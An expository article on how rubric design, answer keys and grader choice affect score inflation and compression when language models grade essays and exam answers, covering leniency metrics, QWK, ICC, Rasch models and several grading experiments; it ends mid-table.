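# How rubric design and required justifications affect score inflation in grading by language models

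## What score inflation is and how it is measured

Score inflation means giving scores that are, on average, higher than the work deserves. Teachers, language examiners and managers all inflate scores, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can too. People now use these models to grade essays, exam answers and the output of other language models. A language model used this way is called a model grader or, in much of the technical literature, an "LLM judge".

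A language model usually grades work from a prompt that contains the work and a rubric, which is a written scoring standard. The rubric lists criteria (the aspects scored separately, such as organisation or a required fact), describes the levels of performance, and sometimes includes a reference answer that should earn full marks. The model then generates a number for each criterion, often with written reasons, and ordinary code adds up the numbers. This method is called analytic scoring. With a holistic rubric, the model generates one overall number instead.

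An error on one criterion changes the total score in proportion to that criterion's weight. The first-year writing course in Kuwait studied in *Analyzing rater severity in a freshman composition course* gives 40% of the total to the body paragraphs, 20% each to the introduction and conclusion, and 10% each to vocabulary and to grammar and mechanics. A grader who is ten points too generous on the body paragraphs adds four points to the total, while the same error on vocabulary adds one. Being ten points too generous on every criterion adds ten points, because errors in the same direction do not cancel.

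The usual stand-in for the score a piece of work "deserves" is a reference score, which is the score trained human graders gave the same work. A high average alone is not evidence of inflation, since the class may have written well. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, distinguishes two ways of judging a grader. An internal comparison is with other graders, while an external comparison is with benchmark scores that experts have agreed on. Claims of inflation require an external comparison, because a grader who is more lenient than colleagues may still be too harsh by the benchmark.

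### Leniency, compression and random disagreement

Let $S_i$ be the grader's score for piece of work $i$, $R_i$ the reference score, and $n$ the number of pieces. Leniency is the average gap:

$$b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (S_i - R_i)$$

A positive $b$ means inflation by that many marks on average. A negative $b$ means severity.

Compression concerns the spread of the scores. Its measure is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the grader's scores from the reference scores:

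$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(S_i - \bar S)}{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}$$

The bars denote averages. If two essays are ten marks apart in the reference scores, the grader's scores for them differ on average by ten marks when the slope is 1 and by five when it is 0.5, so with the lower slope weak work gains relative to strong work. Researchers who study human raters call it central tendency when scores cluster around the middle of the scale and restriction of range when they cluster elsewhere. The three instructors in the Kuwaiti course, for instance, gave 70 and 80 more often than other scores.

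Whatever the average gap and the slope leave unexplained is random disagreement, $\varepsilon_i$. It averages zero, but it can be large for a single essay. The average squared gap between grader and reference splits exactly into the three parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (S_i - R_i)^2 = b^2 + (\beta - 1)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(R) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

Only $b$ is inflation in the strict sense. Compression can leave the average untouched and still inflate the scores of the weakest writers.

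### Five essays and two graders

Suppose five essays, marked out of 20, with a cutscore (the lowest passing mark) of 10.

| Essay | Reference | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, fail | 4, fail | 8, fail |
| 2 | 6, fail | 6, fail | 10, pass |
| 3 | 8, fail | 8, fail | 12, pass |
| 4 | 10, pass | 10, pass | 14, pass |
| 5 | 12, pass | 12, pass | 16, pass |

Both graders put the essays in the right order, and both have a Pearson correlation of 1 with the reference. Yet grader B is four marks too lenient and passes two essays that should fail. The correlation does not reflect this because its calculation subtracts each grader's average from their scores, which removes leniency, and divides by each grader's spread, which removes the effect of a shallow slope.

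Real graders behave this way too. In a chapter for the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Eckes analysed trained raters of a German language exam with four score levels. Raters 13 and 03 had 21 essays in common. Their scores correlated at 0.66, but they gave the same level to only 24% of the essays, and rater 03 gave the other 16 a higher level than rater 13 did. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found a similar pattern in twelve model graders. Their correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

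Whether this matters depends on how the scores are used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a psychology paper on ratings of photographs, explains that consistent ordering is enough for picking the highest and lowest, but selection above a fixed score needs absolute agreement. A scholarship committee can therefore use grader B to choose the best two essays, but an examination board can't use it to decide which essays reach a pass mark.

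Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) does respond to leniency. It is the commonest index in studies of model essay grading, according to the research synthesis *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025). *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) defines it through a table of score pairs, in which each disagreement counts by the square of its size. In the symbols used above, that definition comes to

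$$\mathrm{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (S_i - R_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \sum_j (S_i - R_j)^2}$$

The numerator is the average squared gap between the grader's scores and the reference scores. The denominator is the average squared gap expected if the grader's scores were shuffled among the essays, calculated by pairing every grader score with every reference score. For grader B, the numerator is 16 and the denominator is 32, so QWK is 1 − 16/32 = 0.50. Grader A's QWK is 1.

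QWK has two weaknesses as a detector of inflation. First, it doesn't distinguish leniency from harshness, so a grader four marks too harsh on every essay would also get 0.50. Second, it depends on how widely the essays' scores are spread. If the reference scores were 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, the same four marks of leniency would give a QWK of 0.80. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* (Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena) describes a common rule that an automated scorer needs a QWK of at least 0.70, so the wider spread would be enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance. The paper also gives an example in which two raters score three essays 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, for a QWK of 0.50. Replacing the shared 3 with a shared 4 raises QWK to 0.78, although the raters still agree on only one essay. Albatarni and Elsayed, in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating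 Automated Essay Scoring Models*, likewise found unstable or misleading values when they varied the size of the dataset, the balance of scores and the score range.

The intraclass correlation handles leniency more openly, because it comes in two versions. Both divide the variance between pieces of work by a total variance:

$$\mathrm{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{work}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{work}} + \sigma^2_{\text{grader}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \mathrm{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{work}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{work}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

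The consistency version leaves out the variance between the graders' averages. For grader B and the reference, the three variances are 10, 8 and 0, so consistency is 1.00 and absolute agreement is 0.56. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both whenever they differ, because consistency higher than agreement is a sign of systematic bias. The direction of the bias has to be read from $b$, since neither coefficient shows it.

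The false-pass rate is closest to what students and examiners care about, but it needs a stated denominator. Grader B's two false passes are 40% of all essays, 67% of the essays that should have failed and 50% of the essays that passed. The rate also depends on how many essays lie just below the cutscore, so it applies only to the exam on which it was measured.

Compression can cause errors that the average doesn't show. If grader B instead awards 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, average leniency is still four marks and the correlation is still 1, but the weakest essay now gains six marks, the strongest gains two, and all five pass. If the marks are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, $b$ is zero, but the grader wrongly fails essay 4. With a cutscore of 7, the same marks would wrongly pass essay 2. A grader with no inflation on average can therefore err in either direction, depending on the cutscore.

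### A second meaning of "leniency"

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) defines leniency differently. It had models classify answers as correct or incorrect, and measured leniency as the share of a grader's errors that are false passes. By that definition, a grader whose only mistake in 600 verdicts is a false pass is 100% lenient, and so is grader B. Grader A has no leniency value because it made no errors.

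The two quantities can differ greatly in size. In their experiment, false passes made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompts and 52.4% with the most detailed ones. The graders were right 96.5% of the time on average. At that accuracy, false passes outnumber false fails by about 2.2% of all answers in the first case and about 0.2% in the second. The proportion of answers accepted therefore falls by only about two percentage points, while the share of errors that are false passes falls by twenty-nine. That share shows which way a grader leans when it errs, but it is a poor measure of how far scores have risen.

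### The many-facet Rasch model

Comparing averages works when every grader scores the same work. Human examiners rarely do, and a rater with a low average may just have had weak essays. The many-facet Rasch model, which the measurement researcher Mike Linacre set out in 1989, separates the two explanations:

$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \lambda_j - \tau_k$$

$P_k$ is the probability that a piece of work gets score $k$ on a criterion, and $P_{k-1}$ the probability that it gets the score one step lower. The left side is thus the logarithm of the odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores. On the right:

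- $\theta_n$ is the ability of writer $n$, or the quality of the work.
- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of criterion $i$. High scores for accuracy may be harder to get than high scores for layout.
- $\lambda_j$ is the severity of grader $j$.
- $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step from $k-1$ to $k$. The last step to full marks is often a steep one.

All four are measured in logits. When the right side is zero, the two neighbouring scores are equally likely, and a grader one logit more lenient would give the higher one 73% of the time. In the Council of Europe data, rater 13 had a severity of 2.09 and rater 03 had a severity of −2.01. That difference of 4.1 logits makes the odds of the higher level about sixty times greater with rater 03, for the same essay and criterion. Severity across all 18 raters spanned 4.64 logits, nearly a third of the span in examinees' proficiency, even after extensive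 rater training. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) had reported a similar span of 4.26 logits among 29 raters at another sitting of the exam.

The equation does not require a human grader. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that evaluation frameworks treat an automated rater like any other rater and require evidence of its agreement, severity and fairness. The calculation is often less necessary for model graders, though, because each of them can score every essay. Sunkavalli had each model do so, and the Rasch model ranked their severity in the same order as plain averages did.

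Severity values need careful interpretation because they depend on where zero is set. Eckes set it at the average of the raters, so his values measure only how raters differ from one another. If all 18 had been two marks too generous, his severity values would not have changed. Sunkavalli set zero at the human score, so severity measures how far a grader departs from that score. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one statistical model to human raters and a separate one to language-model graders. Without some further link between them, these fits can describe differences within each group but cannot show which group is more lenient. The basic equation also gives each grader a single severity for all work, so compression shows up only indirectly, as a poor fit between the statistical model and that grader's scores.

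### Halo

Halo is an error in which a general impression of the work pulls the scores on separate criteria together, so it can occur in analytic scoring but not in holistic scoring. For example, a fluent essay that omits two required facts gets a high mark for content, and a clumsy essay with all the facts gets a low one. Halo therefore inflates some criterion scores and deflates others, and it raises the average only if the impressions are mostly favourable.

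Criterion scores can correlate without a halo effect, because people who organise an essay well tend to write good sentences too. Researchers therefore usually fit the Rasch model, subtract the score it predicts for each essay on each criterion, and correlate the remainders, called residuals. In Sunkavalli's data, the raw correlations between criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across language models, and the residual correlations from 0.15 to 0.49. Residual correlations also depend on which graders are included in the fit. The same trained human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when he fitted the Rasch model to humans alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when he fitted it to humans and language models together, so halo values from different studies are hardly comparable.

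### Errors in the reference

Every external measure above treats the reference score as correct, but human scores contain errors. Random errors do not bias the estimate of $b$, but they lower the correlation and flatten the slope. If 70% of the variance in the reference reflects real quality and the rest is noise, a perfect grader would have a slope of 0.7 and its scores would look compressed. Sunkavalli checked for this with four sets of American school essays, each scored independently by two raters. He sorted the essays by one rater's scores and compared the model graders' scores with the other rater's, so that the first rater's mistakes could not create the pattern. Compression remained clear on two sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the fourth.

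Systematic error in the reference is worse, because it directly shifts $b$. Agreement between human raters is weak protection against it. Of the 14 rater pairs in the Council of Europe chapter, two tied for the highest weighted kappa, at 0.67, because the raters in each pair shared a bias. One pair consisted of the two most severe raters on the panel, and the other of two lenient raters, including the most lenient.

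Sometimes the reference scores are themselves inflated. Sunkavalli's check used essays from ASAP, a standard public collection in research on automated scoring. Doewes and colleagues point out that for four of its eight essay prompts, the official score is the higher of the two raters' scores. If two equally strict raters differ by one point on 40% of essays, the official score is on average 0.2 points above the raters' average, and a model grader that matches their average looks too severe by that amount. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge a different problem with their correct-or-incorrect task. They treated a verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of their 60 grader set-ups agreed on it, so a mistake that nearly all the models shared would count as a correct answer.

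These problems affect comparisons between graders less than claims about any one grader. If the reference is too high by some constant, every grader's $b$ is too low by the same constant, and the difference between two graders does not change. When Sunkavalli measured severity from the model graders' own average instead of the human score, the 219-point spread and the order of the models stayed the same. Only the zero point moved, so whether a given model counted as lenient or severe depended on the choice of reference.

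## Which graders inflate scores, and why

### Human ratings rise when pay depends on them

A manager who gives an employee a low rating may cost that person a raise, and then has to explain the rating face to face. In 1951 Taylor and Wherry predicted that ratings used for pay and promotion would therefore be more lenient than ratings collected only for research. Later studies split about evenly on whether they were right. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) pooled 22 experiments that varied the purpose of the ratings, with a combined sample of 57,775. Ratings meant for decisions such as pay were on average 0.25 standard deviations higher than ratings meant for research or staff development, or 0.32 after correcting for the unreliability of ratings.

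Neither set of ratings had an external benchmark, so this is a difference between two values of $b$, the average leniency. It is good evidence that consequences push ratings up, but it does not show how far either set was from true performance. The effect also varied widely: 0.41 in workplaces and 0.09 in laboratories; 0.50 among raters from real organisations and 0.22 among students; and 0.40 when people rated their subordinates and 0.09 when they rated their superiors. Some of these groups are small (there were only six laboratory studies), but the differences suggest that purpose matters most when real managers rate their own staff.

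In *Social Preferences and Rating Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Kusterer and Sliwka (2022) knew each worker's true score exactly, a benchmark the older studies lacked. They paid 780 people on Amazon's MTurk piecework site to type out text from 100 hard-to-read images. Other people, who would never meet the workers, acted as supervisors. They saw a worker's results from one page of ten images and estimated the worker's percentage score over all ten pages. When nothing depended on the rating, the average rating was 43.2 and the average true score was 42.6, which is no detectable inflation. When the researchers paid the worker two cents per rating point, the average rating rose by 8.3 points to 51.5, about a third of a standard deviation of the ratings, although true performance was the same.

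Rewarding supervisors for accuracy cut leniency from 8.7 points to 4.2, even though a ten-point error cost them only four cents and a fifty-point error cost a dollar. After allowing for the page each supervisor saw, Kusterer and Sliwka estimate that the reward removed about two thirds of the bonus effect. Without a bonus, supervisors were not lenient, and the reward did not change the average.

Sympathy for the worker explains less of this than one might expect. Kusterer and Sliwka also measured the supervisors' generosity by having them divide money between themselves and another worker. Without a bonus or an accuracy reward, the more generous supervisors rated more leniently. The bonus largely closed this gap, because the less generous supervisors raised their ratings more. Generous supervisors also spent 28% longer on the rating and made smaller errors. Perhaps some of the others were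 lenient because a high rating did them no harm and saved them the effort of working out an accurate one.

### How uncertainty can produce inflation

A rater who wants to be accurate can still inflate scores. *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* (Golman and Bhatia, 2012) shows how, using a model of a manager rating employees. Employees' true competence $x$ varies around an average $\bar x$ with standard deviation $\theta$. The manager sees a signal $y$, which is $x$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and chooses a rating $z$. The manager feels 1 unit of regret for each point of overrating and $\lambda$ units for each point of underrating, where $\lambda$ is greater than 1.

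The manager first forms a best estimate by pulling the signal towards the average, since an unusually good signal probably includes some luck. Then comes the asymmetry. Adding a point to the rating saves $\lambda$ units if the employee is better than the rating and costs 1 unit if the employee is worse. It pays to keep adding until the probability of having overrated reaches $\lambda/(\lambda+1)$. The resulting rating is

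$$z = \bar x + \frac{\theta^2}{\theta^2+\sigma^2}\,(y-\bar x) + q_\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\theta^2}{\sigma^2+\theta^2}}$$

where $q_\lambda$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $\lambda/(\lambda+1)$. The fraction before $(y-\bar x)$ is the compression slope $\beta$, and the last term is the leniency $b$.

The numbers in this table are illustrative, not data. The first row is Golman and Bhatia's example, with an average competence of 50, $\theta = 8$ and a manager who minds underrating six times as much as overrating. The other rows change only the noise.

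| Noise $\sigma$ | Slope $\beta$ | Leniency $b$ | Rating after a signal of 60 | Rating after a signal of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.64 | 5.1 | 61.5 | 48.7 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 3.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

The weaker employee gains most from the noise, because compression and leniency both raise a low rating but nearly cancel out for a high one. With no noise, the manager gives the true score, however much underrating hurts. If $\lambda$ is 1, compression remains but leniency disappears. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the manager rates too harshly. Golman and Bhatia conclude that unambiguous criteria should reduce both inflation and compression by reducing the noise.

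That conclusion depends on the assumed shape of the regret. Kusterer and Sliwka use an older kind of model, in which the rater values each extra point for the worker at $a$ and pays a cost of $c/2$ times the squared error. The best rating is then

$$z = E[x \mid y] + \frac{a}{c}$$

that is, the best estimate plus a constant. Noise still compresses these ratings, but the constant does not contain $\sigma$, so better information would leave average leniency where it was. Only a smaller stake or a larger penalty for error would reduce it.

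Kusterer and Sliwka tested the difference by showing some supervisors four pages instead of one. Ratings followed the observed performance more closely, with a slope of 0.72 instead of 0.49, as both models predict. Average ratings fell by about one point, which was not statistically significant. They point out that experiments on buyer feedback in online markets did find more leniency under uncertainty, so the matter isn't settled. Their experiment changed only the amount of evidence, not the clarity of the criterion, since "percentage of images typed correctly" was already very clear.

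Jawahar and Williams provide limited evidence on whether clear criteria reduce inflation. The purpose effect was 0.34 on ordinary graphic rating scales and 0.03 on scales that describe the behaviour expected at each level, but the second figure comes from just two studies and the difference was not significant. Among human raters, the evidence that incentives cause inflation is strong. Clear criteria plausibly reduce it, but there is little evidence for this so far.

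Incentives also don't fully explain why some raters are more lenient than others. In *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*, McNeal (2019) traces the idea of habitual "high markers" and "low markers" to 1922, and the argument that leniency is partly a stable trait to 1954. McNeal guessed that high-performing employees would be harsher raters, but data from a large healthcare company did not support this.

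### On essays, most model graders are severe

Language models show very large stable differences of this kind. Sunkavalli measured them by giving twelve models from four providers the same essays. The main set was 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination. ENEM essays are scored on five competencies, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total out of 1,000. The second set was 1,400 English essays by American school students, 350 from each of four ASAP tasks. Only eleven models scored the English essays, because one had become unavailable. Each model scored every essay it was given at least three times, without written reasons.

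On the Brazilian essays, the twelve models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 below it. Only one model was lenient. The table shows six of the models.

| Model grader | Gap to human score, Brazilian essays (points of 1,000) | Correlation with human score, Brazilian essays | Average gap, English essays (% of score range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
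| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | −21.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlate equally with the human scores, but their averages are 149 points apart. Someone choosing among the twelve models by correlation alone would miss this gap. Sonnet 4.6's 189-point shortfall is nearly one full step on each of the five competencies.

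On the English essays, the average scores of the two trained human raters differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, depending on the task. The most lenient and most severe models differed by 15% to 33%. The extremes of eleven graders will naturally be further apart than two graders are, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times that of the human pair. All eleven models were too severe on all four tasks.

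A model's severity on one set of essays does not reliably predict its severity on another. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient grader in Portuguese but the fifth most severe of the eleven in English. Rewording the rubric left the order of the models mostly intact in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English. Randomness in the models' output does not explain these differences, because with the sampling temperature (the setting that controls this randomness) at zero, average scores on the Brazilian essays moved by no more than nine points. Replacing a model with a newer version moved them by as much as 133 points.

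### Severe graders can still inflate weak essays

A grader that is severe on average can still inflate the scores of weak essays. On the Brazilian essays, the models scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of this pattern comes from random errors in the human scores, which make any grader seem to overrate weak essays and underrate strong ones. Each essay has only one human score, so Sunkavalli treats these figures as upper bounds.

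The two-rater check on the English essays removes the artefact, and its results differ by task. All eleven models became more severe as essay quality rose on the first task, by a median of 0.72 points on a five-point range, and they did so on the seventh by a median of 3.28 points on a twelve-point range. Comparing the two human raters in the same way gave the opposite pattern on both tasks, which makes a statistical accident unlikely. The second task showed no compression, and the models favoured the strong essays on the eighth, which asked for long narratives. Model graders therefore compress scores on some kinds of essay, so each exam needs its own check.

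Newer models also tend to grade severely, and not only on essays. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three inexpensive models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) the same rubrics. Seven of their datasets use ordered levels, including sets of learners' essays, chatbot replies and whole dialogues. On six of the seven, all three models gave lower levels on average than the human raters did.

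Some of that severity may come from the human reference scores. The human raters worked from each collection's original instructions, while the models read new versions of the rubrics, and Rao and Callison-Burch accept that unstated rating conventions could produce the gap. They also rounded the human average up whenever it fell halfway between two levels, as it did for 46.8% of the scores on learners' essays. This raises the reference by about 0.23 levels, so a model that matched the unrounded human average would look severe by that amount. Rounding probably does not account for the whole gap, because the three models gave the exact human level for only 14% to 30% of the essay scores, whereas a human rater matched the other raters 51% of the time.

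### Where model graders are lenient

Model graders got their reputation for leniency largely from a different task, deciding whether a short answer is right. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had language models of that period mark answers to 400 trivia questions. The graders had the official answers and replied with one word, "correct" or "incorrect".

Thakur and colleagues described each grader with two probabilities. $P_c$ is the probability that the grader reaches the right verdict on the merits. Otherwise it is in effect guessing, and $P_+$ is the probability that it then marks the answer "correct". Most graders had a $P_+$ well above one half: 0.99 for Llama 2 70B, 0.90 for Llama 3 70B and 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo. JudgeLM, a small model trained for grading, had a $P_+$ of only 0.19.

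A high $P_+$ does not always mean inflated scores. If a share $p$ of the answers is really right, these definitions imply that the pass rate exceeds the true rate by

$$(1-P_c)(P_+ - p)$$

For Llama 3 70B, $P_c$ was 0.87. If half the answers are right, this grader inflates the pass rate by about five percentage points. If 95% are right, it lowers the pass rate slightly, because there are few wrong answers to pass by mistake and many right ones to fail.

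By the same arithmetic, Llama 3 70B would make more false fails than false passes only if over 90% of the answers were right. That share seems unlikely, since the exam takers included models as weak as Llama 2 7B. Yet Thakur and colleagues counted more false fails than false passes among the graders that agreed best with humans. These findings are hard to reconcile for Llama 3 70B, so the evidence that the best models of 2024 were lenient is mixed. The evidence is stronger for the weaker models, whose errors were mainly false passes. Even the best graders passed incomplete answers. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing but only 34% of those that gave just part of the required answer.

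More recently, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four model graders on 70 research mathematics problems written by university mathematicians. Each problem came with an expert's solution and nine solutions by language models, four right and five wrong. The graders scored the solutions from 1 to 10 without a reference answer. The two GPT-OSS models, from OpenAI, used most of the scale. The two Qwen3 models, from Alibaba, gave scores heavily concentrated near 10, although half of the solutions were wrong. This is a ceiling effect, in which so many scores are at the top of the scale that good and bad work become hard to tell apart.

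The larger Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models ranked right solutions above wrong ones about equally often, in 69% and 71% of pairs respectively, with ties counted as half. Once again, graders that ordered solutions about equally well gave very different levels of scores. The Qwen3 scores are clearly too high, but we don't know by how many points, because Son and colleagues had only right-or-wrong labels and nobody had agreed what score a wrong proof with some good ideas should get.

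### Task, answer key or model?

A missing answer key can't fully explain score inflation. Many of the trivia graders were lenient even though they had a key. Nearly all the essay graders were severe, although they had no key because an essay has no single right answer.

The choice of model matters. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS differed on the same solutions, and Sunkavalli's twelve models differed by 219 points on the same essays. Special training may matter too. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Perplexity's Decider, a language model retrained to choose among permitted answers without writing any text. When the question was put one way, Decider gave lower levels than the human raters on only four of the seven collections, and with another version it was about as accurate as the raters on learners' essays.

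A model family can be lenient in one study and severe in another. Qwen3-32B, from the same family as the lenient mathematics graders, scored the Brazilian essays 55 points too low and was also severe on all four English tasks. The models differ in size and the studies used different prompts, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the task affects how leniently a model grades.

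One possible explanation is that model graders start near full marks and deduct for every fault they find. This would make them severe on school essays, which have many visible faults. A 2026 study by Mathew and colleagues, cited by Rao and Callison-Burch, found that models penalise minor errors that human raters let pass. Faults in a research-level proof are hard to see, and a grader that misses them would leave the score high. Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had scored above its own average for the problem, and 71% of them skipped steps that a reader would need to check the argument. The half-complete trivia answers also fit this explanation. A proper test of this conjecture would plant known faults of varying visibility in the same pieces of work.

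### Do the human causes apply to models?

A model grader receives no bonus and never has to face the student, so it lacks the most obvious human motives for inflating scores. But a model trained on human writing could still have learned to give higher scores when a prompt mentions that someone's job or degree is at stake. None of these studies tested this. A simple experiment would be to have a model grade the same essays twice, telling it once that the scores decide who is admitted and once that they are for research only, and then compare the averages.

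Three findings suggest that such an effect would not explain much. Sunkavalli's twelve graders all had the same instructions and stakes, yet they still spread over 219 points. Social pressure should also make graders lenient, but most of the models that graded essays were severe. And among people, the purpose effect was small in the situations most like a model's. Jawahar and Williams found an effect of 0.15 when raters judged a written description of a stranger (only four studies) and −0.04 when they watched a video (only two). Kusterer and Sliwka's online supervisors did inflate the scores of strangers they never saw, but they knew that real money would change hands.

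Uncertainty is a more plausible explanation. A grader that can't fully judge a piece of work does well to score it close to the average, whether or not it has feelings about the writer. This would explain the compression on the first and seventh English tasks, but not the reverse pattern on the eighth. Son and colleagues also found that model graders got worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the problems got harder, as one would expect if the graders were becoming less certain.

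Golman and Bhatia's other parameter, the asymmetry $\lambda$, can also describe a language model if it represents a tilt in the scores rather than regret. The lenient mathematics graders would have a $\lambda$ above 1 and the severe essay graders a $\lambda$ below 1. Fitting $\lambda$ to existing scores does not by itself explain them, but it does yield a prediction. If uncertainty magnifies the tilt, a clearer rubric should lower the scores of a lenient model and raise those of a severe one.

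## What the rubric text and the answer key contribute

Researchers can directly test whether a clearer rubric reduces a grader's bias by having the same models grade the same answers several times, with less of the rubric in the prompt each time. On questions with a definite answer, the official answer usually matters far more than the criteria and level descriptions. Essays have no official answer, and adding rubric text has raised their scores in some experiments and lowered them in others.

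### Removing the rubric piece by piece

For *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) took 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations. The questions cover eight subjects, are worth 1 to 25 points each, and ask for short answers, essays or drawings (which the models described in words). An expensive model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first extracted each question from the published exam papers, along with any official answer, grading criteria and levels the examiners had released. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then answered the questions and graded the answers. Lin ran each of these two models at three reasoning-effort settings, giving six writers and six graders.

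As a basic check, Lin added an empty answer sheet and a sheet containing the official answers. With the full rubric, the graders gave the empty sheet zero in all 432 gradings and gave the official answers an average of 99% of full marks.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for the twelve questions that had several criteria or at least three levels. One condition removed the criteria and levels but kept the official answer. The other also removed the official answer, so the graders saw only the question and the answer to be graded.

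| What the graders saw | Rise in average score (share of full marks) | Agreement between graders (ICC) | Spread between writers, compared with full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | – | 0.880 | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.016 | 0.888 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.074 | 0.628 | 68% |

On a 20-mark question, removing the criteria and levels raises the score by about a third of a mark. Removing the official answer as well brings the total rise to about one and a half marks. The last column gives the median for the five questions on which the writers' scores already differed clearly.

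The 0.074 rise is measured against the scores that the same graders gave with a full rubric. No human marked the answers, so it is unknown how far either set of scores was from what an examiner would have given. The rise may understate the effect of an answer key. Three of the twelve questions were composition tasks for which the examination board publishes no official answer, so there was no key to remove. The answers also averaged about 87% of full marks across all 24 questions, which left little room for inflation, and weaker answers might have gained more.

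### Checking an answer and judging it unaided

A grader with an answer key can spot a wrong answer by comparing it with the key. Without a key, the grader has to solve the question first, and a wrong answer looks fine if the grader makes the same mistake as the writer or can't solve the question at all.

Lin's results for individual questions fit this explanation. Without the key, a mathematics question and a civics question that a grader can work out for itself kept their full spread of scores (108% and 102%). Questions that a grader can only check against the key kept 30% to 36% of their spread, so weak and strong answers got similar marks. The graders also became slightly worse at recognising correct work, giving the official answers an average of only 95.7%. Nagl (2026) reports the same dependence in *SoK*, a review of research on grading legal answers. Without a reference answer, model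 graders agreed with experts only on questions they could answer themselves.

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) compared model and human marks on a university computer vision exam, marked out of 35. The exam required 570 students to write code, and two people marked every script. With the full prompt, Google's inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite scored the scripts 1.78 points below the human average. Without the reference solution, it scored them 3.30 points above. This shift of about five points is nearly twice the 2.61 points by which the two human markers differed on a typical script.

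Removing the general grading guidelines or the breakdown of each question into scorable items changed Flash-Lite's average absolute error by at most 0.12 points, which matches Lin's finding that the criteria add little once the model has the answer key. Removing the solution raised the absolute error by only about 0.8 points, but errors in one direction replaced errors in the other, so this figure does not reflect most of the change.

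Flash-Lite was slightly severe with the reference solution but became lenient without it. This counts against the idea that uncertainty magnifies an existing bias, since removing the solution should then have made Flash-Lite more severe. The result fits better with the conjecture that model graders start near full marks and deduct for the faults they find, because a reference solution helps them find more faults.

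A reference solution may also lead a model to treat a different approach as a mistake. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model built for programming, scored the same exam 7.35 points too low with the reference solution, and its absolute error fell by 3.12 points without it. Habibullah and colleagues suspect that the model followed the solution too closely, which would mean it marked down code that solved the problem another way. On a second exam, in machine learning, removing the reference solution changed the model's error by only 0.16 points, so the effect isn't always this large.

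### When the official answer is not enough

Law exams are harder to grade because a legal problem can have several defensible solutions. A sample solution follows only one of them and, as Nagl points out, does not specify how many points each step should earn. Grading criteria might therefore help more in law than they did in Lin's experiment.

*GradeLegal* (2026) compared the options on German student scripts: 71 take-home papers in criminal law and 16 mock exams in public law. The table shows agreement with the human grades, measured by QWK.

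| Model grader and subject | Neither | Sample solution | Point scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, public law | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2, criminal law | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public law | −0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, criminal law | −0.03 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.1, public law | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.1, criminal law | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

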